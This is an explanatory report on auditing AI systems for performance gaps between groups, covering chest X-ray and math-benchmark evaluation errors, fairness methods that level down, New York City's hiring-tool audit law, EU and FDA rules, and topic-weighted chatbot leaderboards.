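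Labels can be wrong even when someone examined every patient. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) had a radiologist read 1,200 reports that a labeling program had marked as showing no disease. The program was right about only 64.1% of them. It was least accurate for the oldest patients, and the X-ray models also performed worst on that group, so label errors may explain some of the gap between age groups. But older patients often have several illnesses, which makes both their reports and their X-rays harder to interpret, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from wrong labels and how much from the models' own mistakes.

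Evaluation errors accounted for most of one large gap between English and French scores on a math benchmark. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined 250 school math problems that translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 80.0% in French. The grading program used English number formats, so it read "2.000", a French way to write two thousand, as 2. Some translations were also wrong. One English problem asked how many girls were *not* in the Girl Scouts, while the German version asked how many were. With a better grading program and corrected problems, the same model's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2.

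Peter and colleagues looked for bad translations among the problems that most strong models got wrong, and revised the translations until models could solve the problems. This method favors high scores, so it could also have removed some real difficulty. That bias doesn't affect the corrections to the grading program, which accounted for 10 points of the improvement in French. Some gaps also remained after the corrections. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, scored 13.2 points lower in Swahili than in English before them and 12 points lower afterwards.

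### When an adjustment hides the harm

If the labels are right, patients in group B of the scan example get a wrong diagnosis 28% of the time, compared with 16% in group A. A wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient whatever caused it, so the unadjusted figures are the right ones for measuring the harm and for deciding whether the system is good enough to use on B's patients. The adjusted gap is useful for choosing a remedy. If it is close to zero, better scans will probably help more than retraining the model, provided the model already handles hard scans as well as it can.

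But an adjustment can remove the disadvantage the auditor set out to study. Suppose B's scans are hard to read because its clinics have old machines that produce blurred images. If the auditor compares only scans of equal quality, the gap disappears. A reader who saw only that result would conclude that the two groups fare equally well, even though B's patients get worse diagnoses because of the old machines.

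The same problem arose in the emergency-room study. Matching on urgency makes sense if nurses rate equally ill patients as equally urgent, but it hides part of the difference if they underrate the urgency of Black patients' conditions. The researchers repeated the analysis without the urgency rating and got similar results. They also chose not to match on factors such as patients' past use of health care, which might reflect unequal access. An auditor who adjusts for a factor should explain why that factor isn't part of the disadvantage, and publish the unadjusted gap next to the adjusted one.

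Zhang and colleagues argue that not every gap needs correcting, because a diagnosis can be inherently harder in some groups. That is a good reason not to force a model to perform equally well across groups, but a hospital still has to decide whether to rely on the model for the patients it often misdiagnoses.

### Should developers make the metrics equal?

Once an audit has found a gap, a developer can train or adjust the model to close it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object that this often means *levelling down*, or making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. In their example, a system for predicting lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among White ones. The developers first lower the threshold for flagging Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. When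 further false alarms become unacceptable, the developers can still close the rest of the gap by missing more cancers among White patients, which helps neither group.

Standard methods tend to take this step because they are designed to equalize the groups while losing as little overall accuracy as possible. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these predictions. Raising one group a little and lowering the other a little therefore loses less accuracy than raising the worse-off group all the way.

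The outcome can be even worse with image models. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) that existing fairness methods generally lowered accuracy for every group, including the worst-off, and narrowed the gap because the best-off group lost the most. Large neural networks make almost no errors on their training images, so the methods have almost no gap to correct during training. The gap appears on new images, where making the model worse for everyone can also shrink it. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that, with chest X-rays, methods that equalized error rates between ethnic groups improved no group's overall performance. No method improved results for the worst-off group more than balancing the groups in the training data.

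*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 tasks that use tables of personal data, such as credit records, and found a trade-off between groups instead of harm to all. Depending on the method, the share of deserving people in the disadvantaged group who got a favorable decision rose by a large amount in 22% to 88% of tasks, while the corresponding share of the advantaged group fell by a large amount in 25% to 63%. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on the decision being made.

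Chen and colleagues also applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone. That group kept its gains, the advantaged group lost nothing, and the overall share of favorable decisions was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. This could work for a bank that can make a few more loans, but not for a hospital with a fixed number of beds, where giving one group more beds would leave fewer for the other.

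These results are a reason not to make equality the target, but they are not a reason to stop measuring gaps. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality metrics as a warning that a system may be harming some groups, but they propose that developers set a minimum standard for every group, such as the share of cancers the system must find, instead of aiming for equality. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group. Both approaches require publishing each group's results, because a gap can shrink either when the worst-off group's results improve or when the best-off group's results get worse.

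## At what level of detail do laws and developers report results?

Developers usually choose which groups to report results for. New York City law specifies the groups for one kind of AI, the software that employers use to screen job applicants.

### Hiring tools in New York

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For each category of applicants, the auditor divides the number selected by the number who applied to get the *selection rate*. The auditor then divides each category's selection rate by the highest selection rate to get its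 *impact ratio*. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

The auditor must do this for both sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories taken from a federal employment form, and for all 14 combinations. Requiring the combinations is a strength of the law, since the British police software's failure was clearest for Black women. But the law doesn't require results by age or disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites research that traces this omission partly to industry lobbying.

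The law sets no minimum impact ratio either. Many auditors refer to the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb by which US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. According to the city's guidance, Local Law 144 does not require employers to take any particular action whatever the audit finds, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. This can miss a gap at the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose half of the men and half of the women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 5%, which includes 8% of the men and 2% of the women. The published impact ratio would be 1, while the ratio of interview rates would be 0.25.

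### Pooled audits

An employer may rely on an audit that pools data from several employers if the employer gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. The employers may be hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer with enough data for its own audit may still choose the pooled one.

Suppose one employer contributes a tenth of the applicants:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
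|---|---|---|---|
| Other employers | 4,500 of 9,000 | 4,320 of 9,000 | 0.96 |
| One employer | 500 of 1,000 | 250 of 1,000 | 0.50 |
| **Pooled** | **5,000 of 10,000** | **4,570 of 10,000** | **0.91** |

The employer can post the pooled ratio of 0.91, which is well above four-fifths, even though its own ratio is 0.50. If the employer had rejected every woman, the pooled ratio would still be 0.86.

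A pooled audit can also look fine when every employer in it falls short. Suppose one employer selects 80% of 100 men and 56% of 900 women, and another selects 40% of 900 men and 28% of 100 women. Women's impact ratio is 0.7 at both. But most of the women applied to the employer with the higher selection rates, so the pooled rates are 44% for men and 53% for women. The audit would report a ratio of 0.83, with men as the less selected group.

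Gerchick and colleagues collected every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 of them, and found that readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. For example, the audits of the hiring software HireVue posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained many identical figures and probably drew on the same underlying analyses. A table with one row per employer would remove the ambiguity, and the auditor already has the data for it.

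### Categories below 2%

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection or scoring rate, and the reason for excluding it, so a reader can usually work out the missing ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that this rule frequently removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants.

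In the city's sample audit, Native American women are the only one of the 14 combined categories with an impact ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants (0.7%), so an auditor could leave their ratio out, and the lowest remaining ratio would be 0.806. But the 0.789 is based on only seven selected women, and it would have been about 0.90 if the tool had selected one more.

A category's share of applicants is a poor measure of how reliable its selection rate is. In a pooled audit of 500,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude a category of 9,000 people (1.8%), even though its selection rate would be very precise. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, the auditor has to include four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4%. A minimum number of applicants would separate reliable rates from unreliable ones much better, and so would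 a confidence interval, which the rule doesn't require. For the 17 women, the interval would run from roughly 20% to 65%.

### What the published audits leave out

Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem than the 2% rule. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $n$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $k$, and $x$ applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

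$$\frac{k}{n+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{k+x}{n+x}.$$

If a group has 100 known applicants, 50 of whom were selected, and there are another 50 applicants whose group is unknown, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 67%. In the worst case for each group, where all the unknown applicants belong to it, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When the researchers instead divided the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The city doesn't let auditors narrow the range by inferring the missing groups from names or addresses.

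Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rule allows test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. One audit used randomly generated scores and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither can show how the tool treats real applicants.

The city did little to check compliance in the law's first two years. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agreed to most of the recommended improvements. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect more aggressive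 enforcement from the city and to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement wouldn't help with pooled audits that follow the rules.

### European and American rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act covers many more uses than New York's law but is less specific about groups. As passed in 2024, it requires developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software, to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The Act also requires training and test data to reflect where and how the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. It doesn't list the groups or set a minimum sample, so the developer initially chooses which groups to report on.

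To report results by ethnicity or health, a developer needs data that European privacy law protects especially strictly. The Act's 2024 text let developers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only if this was strictly necessary and other data wouldn't do. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widened the legal basis for some bias detection and correction. The National Law Review reported that while the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep the strict-necessity condition and define the permitted uses narrowly.

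The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties. A guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives the delay as 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The duties for listed uses, including the duty to describe a hiring tool's performance for particular groups, now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

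In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices test performance in relevant subgroups, such as those defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and include the results in their applications. FDA guidance is not binding, but the agency can ask for more evidence before it allows a device onto the market. It can therefore demand a breakdown that suits the particular device, which a fixed list like New York's can't provide.

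### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

No law determines how developers or websites rank general-purpose chatbots. On LMArena, one of the best-known leaderboards, visitors enter a prompt, compare two models' answers, and vote for the better one. A topic's weight in the ranking therefore depends on how often visitors ask about it.

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 135,634 of these votes on 53 models, collected from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. More than a thousand were simple greetings, such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons.

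The researchers sorted the prompts into 53 topics and compared each topic's ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics.

Jung and colleagues then built a version of the leaderboard in which users choose the topics that matter to them and set the weights, which can change the ranking. Suppose model P wins 60% of its comparisons on everyday questions and 40% on data processing, while model Q wins 50% and 65%. If data processing gets 5% of the weight, P leads by 59% to about 51%. If it gets half, Q leads by 57.5% to 50%. Q takes the lead once the weight on data processing passes about 29%, so a company that mostly processes data would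 choose the worse model for its work if it relied on the standard ranking.

Ten people who had built or evaluated AI models tried the tool in interviews. The study concludes that it makes evaluation more transparent and easier to fit to a user's needs. Interviews with ten people can't establish whether the tool helps users choose better models.

Users of the tool can set the weights, but the researchers defined the topics, with help from a language model. When the votes are split into 400 narrow topics, each model has an average of about 13 votes per topic, or nine without ties, so a user who puts all the weight on one narrow topic may be ranking models mostly by luck. With the 53 broader topics, the average is about 70 votes without ties, which gives a margin of error of roughly 12 points. A company could also search for weights that rank its own model first, just as a vendor can search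 for regions where its system scores well.

Reweighting can't correct mistaken votes. When exactly one of the two answers to a math problem was correct, visitors voted for it only 74% of the time. Even the mathematics ranking partly measures how much visitors liked the explanations, so someone who needs correct calculations would be better served by a different metric.

### Reasons to withhold detail

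Privacy is a serious reason to withhold results for small groups. In the city's example with 168 applicants, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. If the fourth man knew his own score, he could work out that the other three had all scored higher. Revealing this about job scores may be harmless, but a similar table for a medical test could reveal someone's diagnosis.

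Omitting a small group's results from a report may not keep them private. Suppose a hospital reports that a system misdiagnosed 50 of 1,000 patients, publishes 42 errors among the 988 patients in its larger groups, and omits the last group. Anyone can subtract and find eight errors among 12 patients. To prevent this, the hospital would also have to withhold a second group's results or round the totals. It could instead combine several years of results until the group is large enough to publish, but this would delay publication and hide any recent change.

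Statistical noise is a weaker reason to withhold results, because a publisher can print the number of cases and an uncertainty interval next to each one. Cost is a good reason not to collect thousands of extra labels, but it doesn't justify withholding a breakdown based on labels that already exist. Protecting trade secrets is also a weak reason, because a group's error rate reveals very little about how a model works, though it may embarrass the company that sells it.

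Detailed safety results could also help attackers. For example, a table showing that a model handles jailbreaks badly in Korean could show them where to start. But attackers who can use the model can look for such weaknesses themselves by trying a few jailbreaks in several languages, while an ordinary buyer has no easy way to measure the model's safety. Developers have a stronger reason to withhold the prompts that worked, at least until they have fixed the weakness, than to withhold the jailbreak success rates.

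### Confidential access and case-level results

A developer could give auditors or regulators the full results and publish less. This protects personal data and can still expose a local failure, but only if the people with access look carefully and act. New York's officials found one problem in 32 public audits. British police chiefs knew about the false matches for more than a year before the public did. A confidential audit is more useful if the auditor must publish the groups examined, the number of cases in each, and any group that fell below an agreed standard.

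*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) argues for releasing the result for every test case, with exceptions for privacy and practical constraints. It cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their results in full. Case-level results let readers choose how to group the cases. Jung and colleagues could rearrange LMArena's ranking because the site had released individual votes. Gerchick and colleagues had only summary tables, so they couldn't separate one employer's applicants from another's.

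Releasing every case is easiest for benchmarks, because their questions usually contain no personal data. But a developer could train a model on the published questions, which would make its later scores unreliable, so the evaluator can keep some questions private.

Hiring and medical records need more protection, and removing the names isn't enough. A file that lists only each applicant's employer, sex, race and result contains the same information as a table that counts the applicants in every combination of those four characteristics, including combinations that only one applicant fits. It is better to keep such files where approved researchers can analyze them without taking copies, and to apply the usual minimum group sizes to anything they publish.

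Simpler changes would help too. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the New York audits, partly because employers posted them in different places and formats. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits in a standard, machine-readable format to a public archive that keeps every version.
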